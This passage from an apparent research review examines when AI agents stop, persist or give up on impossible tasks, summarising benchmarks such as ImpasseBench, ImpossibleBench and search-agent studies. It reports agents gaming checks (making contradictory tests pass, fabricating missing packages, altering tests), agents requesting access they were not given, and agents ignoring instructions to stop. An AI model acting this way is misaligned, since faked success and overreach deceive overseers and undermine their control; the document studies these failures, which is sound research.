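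They built the training examples in pairs:

1. They looked for conversations in which a single question and answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The right decision at that point is to stop.
2. They deleted that last exchange and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ask a different question, repeating this until the success rate was below 30%. Here the right decision is to continue.
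3. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and a 3B model learned to reproduce both.

The two conversations in each pair have the same number of questions and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. The pairs gave about 1,950 examples. Liu and colleagues then added earlier points from the conversations, bringing the total to 4,780 examples, 80% of them labelled "continue".

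The researchers cut off a 1.7B-parameter model's reasoning at ten points on each of 2,000 maths problems. If answering at a point succeeded more often than thinking further, they labelled that point "stop" and took the matching "continue" example from earlier in the same reasoning.

The CaRT paper compared its trained model with the untrained model and with a copy trained on the same number of randomly drawn examples. It also compared each model with a fixed rule that stopped after the same average number of questions, to separate the effect of stopping at the right time from the effect of asking more questions.

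The untrained model rarely chose to stop, however much information it had. The copy trained on random examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Neither did much better than the fixed rule. CaRT tended to stop around the answers that made a diagnosis possible, and it diagnosed patients correctly more often than the fixed rule did. On skin conditions, which weren't in the training data, its advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the fixed rule. On AIME 2025, CaRT solved more problems than the untrained model and used fewer tokens.

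The paired examples contributed most of the improvement. On 102 test conversations built the same way, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time, and a model trained on pairs without explanations did so 85% of the time. Adding the explanations lowered this to 66% but improved results on ordinary conversations.

Training can therefore teach a small model to recognise when it has enough information. CaRT's medical test does not show whether training can also teach a model to recognise a hopeless case, because Liu and colleagues removed every conversation in which the success rate never reached 10%.

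Adding reinforcement learning to CaRT, with a reward of +1 for each correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for each wrong one, made the conversations longer. In maths, it made the reasoning slightly longer without improving results. This training did not reward completing the task, so a completion reward isn't the only thing that can lengthen runs. Most examples in the medical data called for continuing, so a model that continued when unsure would usually have been right, which may explain the longer conversations.

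### Training on tasks that can't be solved

The clearest before-and-after result on admitting failure comes from models without tools. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* tested models on maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely reversed that drop, and the improvement carried over to factual questions. But these models either answered or declined, so the result is more about what a model reports when it finishes than about how long it works.

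Rewards for abstaining can miss the same distinction. *Synthesize and Reward* gives a reward of 1 on an impossible task if the agent makes no tool calls and 0 otherwise. An agent that makes one call, learns that the task is impossible and stops gets the same 0 as an agent that keeps trying. This teaches agents to recognise impossible tasks before starting, but many tasks only turn out to be impossible along the way. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 to admit failure on infeasible tasks comes closer to teaching agents to stop in those cases.

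### Other explanations for persistence

Many papers blame completion training after observing only behaviour. Ye and colleagues had a language model judge 221 runs by Qwen3.5 models of two sizes, and it classed 68% of the calls as removable. The problem was about equally common at both sizes, so they suggest that the training objective is more to blame than any one model's competence. But the two models come from the same family and ran with the same tools, so they share much besides their objective. *LightSearcher* (2025) similarly attributes excessive calls to the drive to maximise accuracy.

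Comparisons between unrelated models are even weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues found that, on easy arithmetic problems, four models trained on outcomes made 65% more calls on average than six general-purpose open models. One of the four, ReTool-32B, accounts for almost all of the difference. The other three average 0.87 calls, against 0.86 for the general-purpose models. Frontier coding models also differ widely in how often they stop when a task has become impossible, so training to complete tasks does not by itself determine whether a model stops.

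At least four other explanations could account for some of the persistence.

An agent that persists too long may be following instructions to keep going until the task is done. Prompting for restraint had modest effects in Ye and colleagues' tests. A low-effort tag reduced the untrained 9B model's calls from 8.26 to 7.01 and lowered its success rate by 3.2 points. Stating a call budget in the prompt raised its calls slightly, to 8.50. With the low-effort tag, the trained model made 3.42 calls. Training clearly had the larger effect in these tests, but prompting for persistence could have a stronger effect than prompting against it.

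If a harness ends a run only when the agent submits an answer, an agent that has no answer can only guess or continue. Some harnesses could also restart an agent that stops. None of the training experiments above varied how a run could end.

**Imitation.** Models learn from text by people, who may be more likely to publish a solution than a record of giving up, but these experiments don't test this possibility. Imitating recorded runs does affect tool use, since Hu and colleagues got opposite changes in it from the same reward. Habits from earlier training can also last. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model first rewarded for using tools still made three to five calls per problem in a later stage that gave no extra reward for them.

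Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found a built-in bias towards calling tools in six models from three families. When the internal signals for and against a call were equally strong, the models still tended to make the call. Adjusting the models' internal activity to cancel this bias reduced unnecessary calls and barely affected necessary ones. Any stage of training could have produced the bias.

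An agent may persist because it hasn't been told it can stop and expects a justified stop to count as failure. The *DMAIC-Bench* results suggest that this matters a great deal for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't explain the general pattern.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would train four copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same algorithm, prompt, tools, step limit and amount of training, and vary only the reward. The first copy would be rewarded only for completing the task. The second would also lose some reward for every step, whether or not the run succeeded. The third would get the completion reward and also some reward for accurately reporting failure, and the fourth would have both changes. The fourth is necessary because rewarding honest reports doesn't make an agent stop sooner if further attempts carry no penalty.

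The researchers would then test the copies on solvable tasks and on closely matched impossible ones. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible versions of tasks by running several agents on a task, finding the tools that every successful run used, and removing them. To test whether an agent gives up partway through, the researchers could instead make those tools fail during the run.

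They would also need a stated value for success and a known cost per step to tell a well-timed stop from a premature one. Hu and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test from several starting models, and Wang and colleagues' results are a reason to try more than one algorithm. Running each copy with and without explicit permission to stop would show whether rewarding completion creates a habit of continuing that an instruction can't undo.

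Developers are well placed to run such a test because they have copies of their models from before and after each training stage. But none of the developer documents discussed so far, including OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5, attributes a released model's persistence to rewarding it for completing tasks.

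## Do coding agents stop when a task has become impossible?

Researchers don't need to know how a released agent was trained to test whether it gives up on an impossible task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Knowing When to Stop*, using a benchmark called ImpasseBench. They put faults into the environments of solvable bug-fixing tasks and measured how long each agent kept working once it had enough evidence that it needed outside help.

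### Twelve faults in solvable tasks

The benchmark has 102 tasks from ten Python projects. The agent can run shell commands, edit files, and end the run by calling a completion tool, where it can state that it couldn't verify its work. The harness ends the run after 80 steps, or after three replies in a row without a tool call. The step limit is generous, since 98.5% of runs finish within it when there is no fault or the fault clears by itself.

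Chen and colleagues added one of twelve faults at a time:

- Six faults last for the whole run and need outside help. The disk is read-only or full, the agent can't read or can't change the source code, a required package is unavailable, or the sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the agent's commands) fails early on.
- Three faults block testing but leave room for useful edits. The agent can't read the tests, the Python installation is damaged, or the sandbox fails after the agent has changed the code.
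- Two faults clear on a retry. A version-control command fails once, or the sandbox rejects two calls.
- In the last case, the reported bug is already absent.

An agent can pass all the tasks only if it keeps trying when a fault is temporary and gives up when a fault is lasting.

Each lasting fault has a card, hidden from the agent, that lists the observations needed to establish it. A program checks every call and its output against the card and marks the step by which the agent has made all of those observations. One error message is enough for a read-only disk. For source code that the agent can't change, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen who owns the file or failed to change its permissions. A missing package requires a failed import and a failed attempt to install it. A dead sandbox requires three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version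 of the fault produces the same error twice. Meeting these requirements gives the agent reasonable evidence of a lasting fault but doesn't prove that no repair exists.

Eight models attempted the tasks, with and without an additional tool for asking a human for help. This produced 19,371 runs.

### What agents did with the evidence

Without the additional tool, agents facing the six faults that need outside help collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, at about step 7.5 on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the evidence, and 33.5% used up the budget. That last share is 34.0% if we count only tasks on which the agent found sufficient evidence both with and without the tool.

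The averages hide very large differences between models.

| Model | Solved with no fault | Calls after the evidence | Runs that reached the limit | Reached the limit, with the help tool | Runs that asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
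| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Coding ability doesn't explain the differences, since the two strongest models and the two weakest almost never reached the limit. On tasks without a fault, Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in only 4.9% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 1.0%, so their long runs aren't just how they normally work.

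The early sandbox failure produces the clearest cases of over-persistence, because every later command returns the same connection error. After three such errors in a row, Kimi K2.5 made another 70.6 calls on average, and 79% of them exactly repeated an earlier one. Haiku 4.5 made 74.0, and only 6% were exact repeats, although differently worded commands may amount to the same attempt. Even the GPT-5.6 models made between 14 and 17 further calls.

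In 3.8% of the runs with lasting faults, the agent also made an unsafe request, trying to get access it had not been given or to undermine the existing tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18.0% of its runs, and the two Qwen models never did. These figures include requests that the system refused. Every run with an unsafe request had at least one after the evidence was sufficient. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that over-persistence drives such behaviour, but the timing alone is weak evidence, because an agent has little reason to look for a way around a barrier before it has met one.

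### A tool for asking a human

The tool for requesting help ends the run and files a report describing the problem, the evidence, the attempted repairs and the help needed. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of runs with and without the tool, matched by model, task and fault. Agents found the evidence equally early with or without the tool, but acted on it sooner with it. The mean number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after finding the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, partly because shorter runs leave fewer chances to make one.

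The tool made little difference when packages were missing. Agents filed only two reports in 264 such runs, and the share of runs that ended acceptably fell from 43.9% to 39.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some agents also asked for help too soon. When the sandbox rejected two calls and then recovered, ten of the 816 runs with the tool ended in a request for help and an empty patch. Nine of the ten were among the 15 GPT-5.6 Terra runs in which the first error appeared in the file editor. None of the 87 Terra runs in which it appeared in the shell ended this way. Continuing would often have worked. Of the Terra and Kimi K2.5 runs that continued after the error appeared in the editor, all 14 produced a patch, and eight passed the tests. Across both temporary faults, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the average change across all eight models was close to zero.

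### A monitor for a model that rarely asks

Qwen3-Coder 30B usually ended its runs by declaring its work complete but unverified, so it stopped fairly early but did not ask for the help that would have let it finish. Chen and colleagues gave its harness a monitor, a set of rules that checks tool outputs for patterns such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused change of permissions. When a pattern appears, the harness reminds the agent of these observations and offers a partly completed report, but the agent still decides what to do.

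They tested the monitor on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues, with five of the lasting faults. If the agent asked for help, a script repaired the environment and the agent continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3% without it, and solved 21.8% of tasks, up from 7.6%. More than half of the additional solutions came from one fault, source code that the agent couldn't change, where solved tasks rose from 2 to 43 of 102.

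This is evidence that timely requests for help are useful when someone responds to them. It provides little evidence about whether agents persist too long, because the model reached the step limit in only one of 510 runs even without the monitor.

The monitor also failed a safety criterion that the researchers had set in advance. The criterion allowed no observed drop in the share of tasks solved and required the data to rule out a loss of 3 percentage points. On 149 tasks without a fault, the model solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it, and the data were compatible with a loss of up to 10.7 points. The small drop was probably due to chance, since the monitor sent no reminders on these tasks.

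GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 reports in which agents asked for help during the main experiment, without seeing which model wrote them, and judged that 74.1% contained enough information to act on and the rest needed clarification. Nearly all the reports fully described the problem, the help needed and the conditions for resuming work, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. Models that often asked for help didn't necessarily write good reports. Kimi K2.5 filed a report in 82.0% of runs, but only 52.7% of its reports were sufficient. The ratings warrant some caution because Terra gave its own reports the highest score (92.1%) and the researchers didn't measure whether people would agree with its judgements.

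### Does ImpasseBench show that completion training is to blame?

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training agents to complete tasks, but they didn't vary any model's training, so their results can't test this. That explanation also has to account for the four models that almost never reached the limit. GPT-5's training rewarded admitting failure on infeasible tasks. Similar training could explain the GPT-5.6 results, but the experiment can't test that either.

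The faults are artificial too. Chen and colleagues based them on documented system errors but planted them in disposable containers, where an agent may reasonably assume that fixing the environment is part of its job. The same agent might stop sooner on a company's live system. The benchmark also doesn't penalize agents for using more steps, so they had little to lose by using all 80.

The effect of the help tool is hard to interpret because the tool came with new instructions to hand over persistent problems that the agent couldn't resolve. The agents could already end a run honestly without the tool, but they may have lacked a clear statement that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable.

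Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting tool separately from a written rule. She gave eight models nine programming problems whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained wrong answers. An agent could cheat by making the tests pass without properly solving the problem. Each setting had 360 runs.

| Setting | Runs with cheating |
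|---|---|
| Neither tool nor written policy | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Both the tool and the policy helped, and the policy helped more. The instructions therefore probably contributed to the effect in ImpasseBench, though cheating and over-persistence are different outcomes. Gomez found no detectable difference in messages per run between the first setting and the last. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the tool and the policy, it filed a report in 53.3% of its runs, and the runs with a report were longer than its other runs. Continuing after a report made sense here because the problems were still solvable.

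### When an agent can fake success

An agent facing defective tests can keep working, admit defeat, or pass the tests by violating the specification. To measure how often agents do the last, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so any run that passed must have violated it. The prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks based on real software issues when the tests contradicted one another.

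Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run immediately by flagging the task for a human. The cheating rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about as often, improved much less. As in ImpasseBench, a clear way to stop helped some models far more than others.

Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on the simpler problems, but a similar change only lowered it from 66% to 54% on the real software issues. These figures don't show how long agents persisted, because a run that didn't pass may have ended with an honest report or continued until the agent ran out of turns.

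In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a substitute for the package or altered the tests. With no countermeasures, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each did so in all 16 runs. Adding a tool for reporting problems did not change this. Neither model used the tool in any of 48 runs, some of which were on a solvable project.

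A stricter prompt banned substitutes and told the agent to stop and explain which package it couldn't obtain. Luna then reported failure in all 16 runs. With Qwen, preventing most fake successes exposed over-persistence. It cheated in only three runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until the 60-step limit, even though the prompt told it to stop and it could have ended the run at any time.

Matter then combined this prompt with the reporting tool and made the harness end the run as soon as the agent filed a report. Fifteen of Qwen's 16 runs ended in a report, and one reached the limit. These reports don't show that Qwen had decided to stop, because it didn't know that a report would end the run. Matter added the automatic ending because some agents had reported a problem and then kept working.

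The same combination initially failed in Repo2Run, an existing harness for setting up projects. Its prompt puts more emphasis on passing the tests, and after every step the harness reminds the agent to pass them. Even when the agent could report a problem with a tool call, the tests still passed in 13 of 16 runs, which meant the agent had cheated. After Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder, the agent reported the problem in all 16 runs and never cheated. The model was Qwen3.5-Plus throughout. At least in this harness, much of the agent's apparent refusal to give up came from its instructions. The experiments are small, with two impossible projects and 16 runs per setting, but a drop from 13 cheating runs to none is too large to be explained by chance.

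### When the work is already done

An agent may also have nothing useful to do because someone has already fixed the bug. Agents handled this case worst in ImpasseBench. They reported that the bug was absent and left the code alone in only 10.7% of runs without the help tool and 11.5% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the limit on the faults that needed outside help, but without the tool it never responded correctly when the bug was already fixed.

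In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified after applying the fixes themselves. The models made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation.

The prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases when it received only the issue, and in 36.5% when told to edit the code. The rate was 47.5% when it was told to reproduce the bug first, and 88.5% when it was also told that, if the bug was absent, it should report this and change nothing. More reasoning made no significant difference.

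Failing to notice the fix explains only part of this. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model classify the actions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two prompts. The first only asked Sonnet to reproduce the bug, and the second also offered the option of making no changes. Under both prompts, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed. But it left the code alone in 65.5% of cases under the first prompt and 80.5% under the second. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra in *DMAIC-Bench* stopped correctly far more often once its instructions counted a justified stop as completion.

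Gloaguen and colleagues call the pattern an action bias and suggest that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. They didn't vary training either, and in another of their experiments agents showed a different weakness, often failing to make changes that were needed. The agents were given 150 issues to which a weaker model had applied a fix that didn't work. Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The prompt that had prevented unnecessary edits raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%.

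With the plain prompt, both models therefore left the code alone at least as often when it was still broken as when it was correct (65.0% for Sonnet and 60.5% for GPT-5.4 mini). The broken cases may have been harder, since the weaker model had failed to solve them. Still, a bias toward acting would not produce this result by itself. The agents also had trouble telling whether any work remained.

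## Do agents act on their own judgement that a tool has stopped helping?

In ImpasseBench, a program determined when an agent had seen enough evidence of a lasting fault. The agent may have read that evidence differently, so it could have made extra calls because it misjudged the situation or because it judged correctly but didn't act on that judgement. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents thought of each search result and what they did next in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*.

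### A search tool that fails on a schedule

The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question needs facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, including the two with the facts. An agent could search the knowledge base, look up the next sentence containing a keyword, or finish by giving an answer. It could take at most eight actions, including the answer. The standard prompt did not mention this limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

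Zhang and colleagues ran every question under six schedules: the tool always worked, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked twice and then failed for good. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's knowledge base instead of an error message. Neither quitting at the first useless result nor never quitting is right under every schedule, because the tool recovers in some and not in others.

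They recorded three things separately:

- **Judgement.** They copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so asking couldn't change the run.
- **Belief.** In another copy, they asked three of the models for their probability of success if they continued and if they answered at once.
- **Action.** They noted whether the agent then answered or made another call.

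The seven agents were four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning to search.

### Accurate judgements, few stops

Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. The models didn't call everything useless. When they first retrieved a paragraph with the needed facts, four of the five models checked called it useful 77–98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.

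These judgements rarely led the agents to stop. After five useless results in a row from a source that never worked, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On nearly all the other questions, these agents kept searching until they ran out of actions.

The models would have scored higher here by stopping to answer, even if further searching used no resources, because a run that ends without an answer scores nothing. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. When left to continue, it answered only one of them. The 7B and 8B models could recall less, but they were right 15–17% of the time when made to answer and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

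Even when their own estimates favoured answering over continuing, the models seldom answered. Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 5% of these cases and Qwen2.5-7B in about 11%. An agent might know that the results so far are useless and still expect the next one to help, and Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chances of success if it continued. But Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately, which should have made it stop sooner.

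### Why stopping rates are not enough

Suppose an agent always answers after its fifth result, whatever the results were. If the source fails from the start, this agent behaves exactly like one that stops after five failures in a row, so stopping rates on that source can't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues had first planned to measure how much more often an agent answers after four or five failures than after one or two. A simulated agent that decided when to stop based only on how many results it had received scored +0.5 on that measure.

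Their solution is to compare different histories at the same step:

Δ = P(answers, if it judged every result useless) − P(answers, if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful).

They calculate this difference after the third, fourth, fifth and sixth results and take a weighted average. They leave out the last action because it is the agent's final chance to answer. The table shows four imaginary agents and weights the third, fourth and fifth results equally.

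| Imaginary agent | Answers after results 3, 4 and 5, if all were useless | Answers after results 3, 4 and 5, if an earlier one was useful | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers after the fifth result | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | +0.33 |
| Waits for its last action | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 |
| Sometimes answers from earlier useful evidence | 0%, 0%, 0% | 10%, 10%, 10% | −0.10 |

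A positive Δ therefore means that accumulated useless results make the agent more likely to stop. An agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer, so a negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that held earlier useful evidence fixed. With that evidence fixed, each further judgement that a result was useless lowered the 7B and 8B models' probability of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

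### What extra information changed

Agents may keep searching because they lack some information, so Zhang and colleagues gave them several kinds. The table lists the resulting values of Δ.

| Change to the standard set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
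| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, a stated budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Allowing the models to answer from memory barely changed how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved, but it made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, often too soon. When the source recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Its success rate rose from 0.7% to 20.0% when the source never worked, but its average success rate over the six schedules fell from 44.8% to 42.3%.

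With the stated budget, agents were told that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and a counter showed how many actions remained. Average success rose for all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 19.2% to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% under the enforced rule. Many questions evidently went unanswered because the standard prompt didn't mention the limit or the scoring. But when a source was failing, 51–79% of the 7B and 8B models' answers came on the last possible action.

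Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions showed what these models were responding to. The figures below are for a source that never works, with the 8-action value before the arrow and the 16-action value after.

| Model | Stated budget: median answering action | Stated budget: calls per question | Enforced rule: median answering action | Enforced rule: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
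| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

With the stated budget, no model's success on this source changed by more than 2 percentage points, so the extra calls made little difference. A reward for completing the task, with no penalty for extra steps, would favour searching until the deadline and then answering.

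The next condition therefore deducted 0.05 points for each call, with a correct answer earning 1 point. The 7B and 8B models still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 98.5% of questions with a failing source, and its average success reached 66.3%, against 61.1% with the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. Changes to how the harness handled badly formatted replies gave the deduction condition a small advantage. The deduction led Haiku to answer but did not make its timing depend on the evidence, since it answered hardly more often after a longer failure than after a shorter one at the same step.

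The stated rule told agents to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it partly, and the other two open models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed it partly, answering 56.5% of the questions where the source was failing. An agent with an explicit rule doesn't need to estimate what another search is worth, so poor estimates can't fully explain these failures. Small models may be bad at following such a rule over several steps.

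Losing count doesn't explain the failures either. In another condition, the harness added the agent's latest judgement and running count to the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three models tested still didn't stop based on the count.

To test whether agents stay with a failing tool because leaving it means giving up, Zhang and colleagues also gave them a slower backup search that always worked. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. At least this model, then, often fails to switch tools even when switching would let it continue the task.

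### Letting the harness end the search

Under the enforced rule, once the agent has judged five consecutive results useless, the harness removes the search and lookup actions, so the agent can only answer. This produces a positive Δ by design, but whether it would help needed testing.

Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the source never worked, success rose from 0% to 38.0% for Haiku and from 2.7% to 26.7% for Qwen3-32B. On schedules where the source recovered or never failed, the data ruled out a loss of more than 5 points in 18 of 20 tests.

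Part of the gain comes just from making agents answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" verdicts the same. This produced about three-quarters of the enforced rule's gain for Qwen2.5-7B, about half for Llama-3.1-8B, and much less for Qwen3-8B. A crude check of how many words the result shared with the question worked about as well as the model's judgement, so an accurate signal doesn't have to come from the model.

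The rule's threshold also depends on when sources recover. In the main experiment, no source recovered after more than three failures. When sources recovered only after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%, so the agents were right to persist in those runs. An agent that didn't know the schedule couldn't have known that recovery would take five failures, so the main experiment makes persistence look somewhat less reasonable than it was.

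Zhang and colleagues defined Δ after seeing results on the original questions, so they could have chosen a measure that happened to fit. They therefore registered their predictions and repeated the experiment on 300 new questions with the four open models, and all nineteen tests passed. Δ was again below zero without help or with a stated budget. With the enforced rule, Δ was between +0.30 and +0.35, and average success rose by 3.0 to 6.1 points. The pattern also held in a fact-checking task, where a guess is right half the time. The rule added 12.9 to 20.1 points for the 7B and 8B models on that task.

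### Larger models and an agent trained to search

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. At the same step, it answered 12 percentage points more often if the source had failed from the start than if the failure began with the third result. When the source never worked, it gave an answer on 69 of 100 questions. But in another run on the same questions, the enforced rule took effect on 65 of them, and Sonnet had used up its budget on 29 of those 65 when it ran without the rule.

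When allowed to reason at length before acting, Qwen3-32B gave an answer on 97% of questions when the source was failing, up from 11% with its reasoning mode off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the reasoning model answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions. More reasoning made the model stop early instead of late, though its average success across the four schedules tested rose.

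Search-R1 provides limited evidence on the effect of training on outcomes. On a source that never worked, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until the end on 45%. It was no more likely to stop after a longer failure. In total it answered 53% of these questions, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B (52%), a model from the family it was built on. The comparison gives no sign that this training made the agent more persistent, but it is loose because Search-R1 used its own prompt and a different search format. Search-R1 also judged 89% of real results useless, so its judgements are a poor guide to whether a source has failed.

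Most of the controlled comparisons used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the two Claude models were tested in fewer conditions. The knowledge bases were also tiny, and five useless results from a collection of ten paragraphs are much stronger evidence of failure than five from the open web. Paragraphs about an unrelated subject are also easy to dismiss. When the tool instead returned pages on the right topic with the needed facts removed, the open models judged them useless only 76–97% of the time. After five such judgements, they answered on 5–21% of questions, so the gap between judgement and action narrowed but remained.

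### Excessive searching when the tool works

Search agents also make many fruitless calls to working tools. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had labelled the documents containing relevant evidence, so the researchers could check what each search contributed. Depending on the agent, 77–94% of searches added no new evidence. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, used a median of 14 searches, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, used 33.

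Liu, Mao and colleagues describe some of this long searching as "rational continuation under failed retrieval" rather than a failure to stop, because in 48–64% of the unsuccessful runs the agent never found a document sufficient to derive the answer. On the 366 questions where some agents found such a document and others didn't, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. Giving up would therefore have saved searches but produced almost no extra correct answers. On HotpotQA, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer 40% of its questions from memory. The same length of fruitless search can therefore be a serious mistake on one task and nearly harmless on another, if searches use few resources.

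Agents kept searching after they had retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question, so lack of evidence can't explain those later searches. Depending on the agent, 58–74% of them added nothing, though some may have been attempts to check the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that a fixed limit of 20 searches would have lost at least 8–14% of each agent's correct answers.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured wasted searches by cutting off completed runs at earlier points and making the model answer. Across six models, the runs that ended correctly used 70.5% more searches than they needed. The absolute numbers are small (0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough), so most of the waste came from searching when the model needed no search at all. The minimum number of searches is also known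 only in hindsight.

Their test of OpenAI's o4-mini comes closer to measuring the marginal value of effort. They raised the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19 on a set of questions, half of which had no answer. The model answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, 57.4% of the time with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled the cost per correct response.

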